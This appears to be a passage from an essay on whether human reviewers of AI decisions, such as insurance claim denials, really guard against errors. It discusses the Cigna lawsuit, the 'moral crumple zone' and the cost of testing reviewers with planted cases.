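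Another reply is that people in these processes do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility for the outcome. A customer may reasonably want to discuss a refused claim with a person, even one who spots errors no better than the AI does. But the organization should not then describe that person as a safeguard against errors. Someone who is there mainly to take responsibility may also be a moral crumple zone.

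The Cigna case supports both sides. A denial letter signed by a doctor suggests that a doctor has thought about the patient, which is the false reassurance that worries Green. But part of the lawsuit was able to continue because the health plans and state law promised a doctor's decision. Without that promise, the patients would have had much less ground to object to how Cigna made its decisions.

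An office like the one in the example could meet Green's burden of proof. At four minutes each, 200 test cases take a reviewer about 13 hours, less than 1% of a working year, though someone also has to prepare the cases. Meeting it would be harder where disastrous errors are too varied to plant, or where experts disagree about what counts as an error, as the university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant did.
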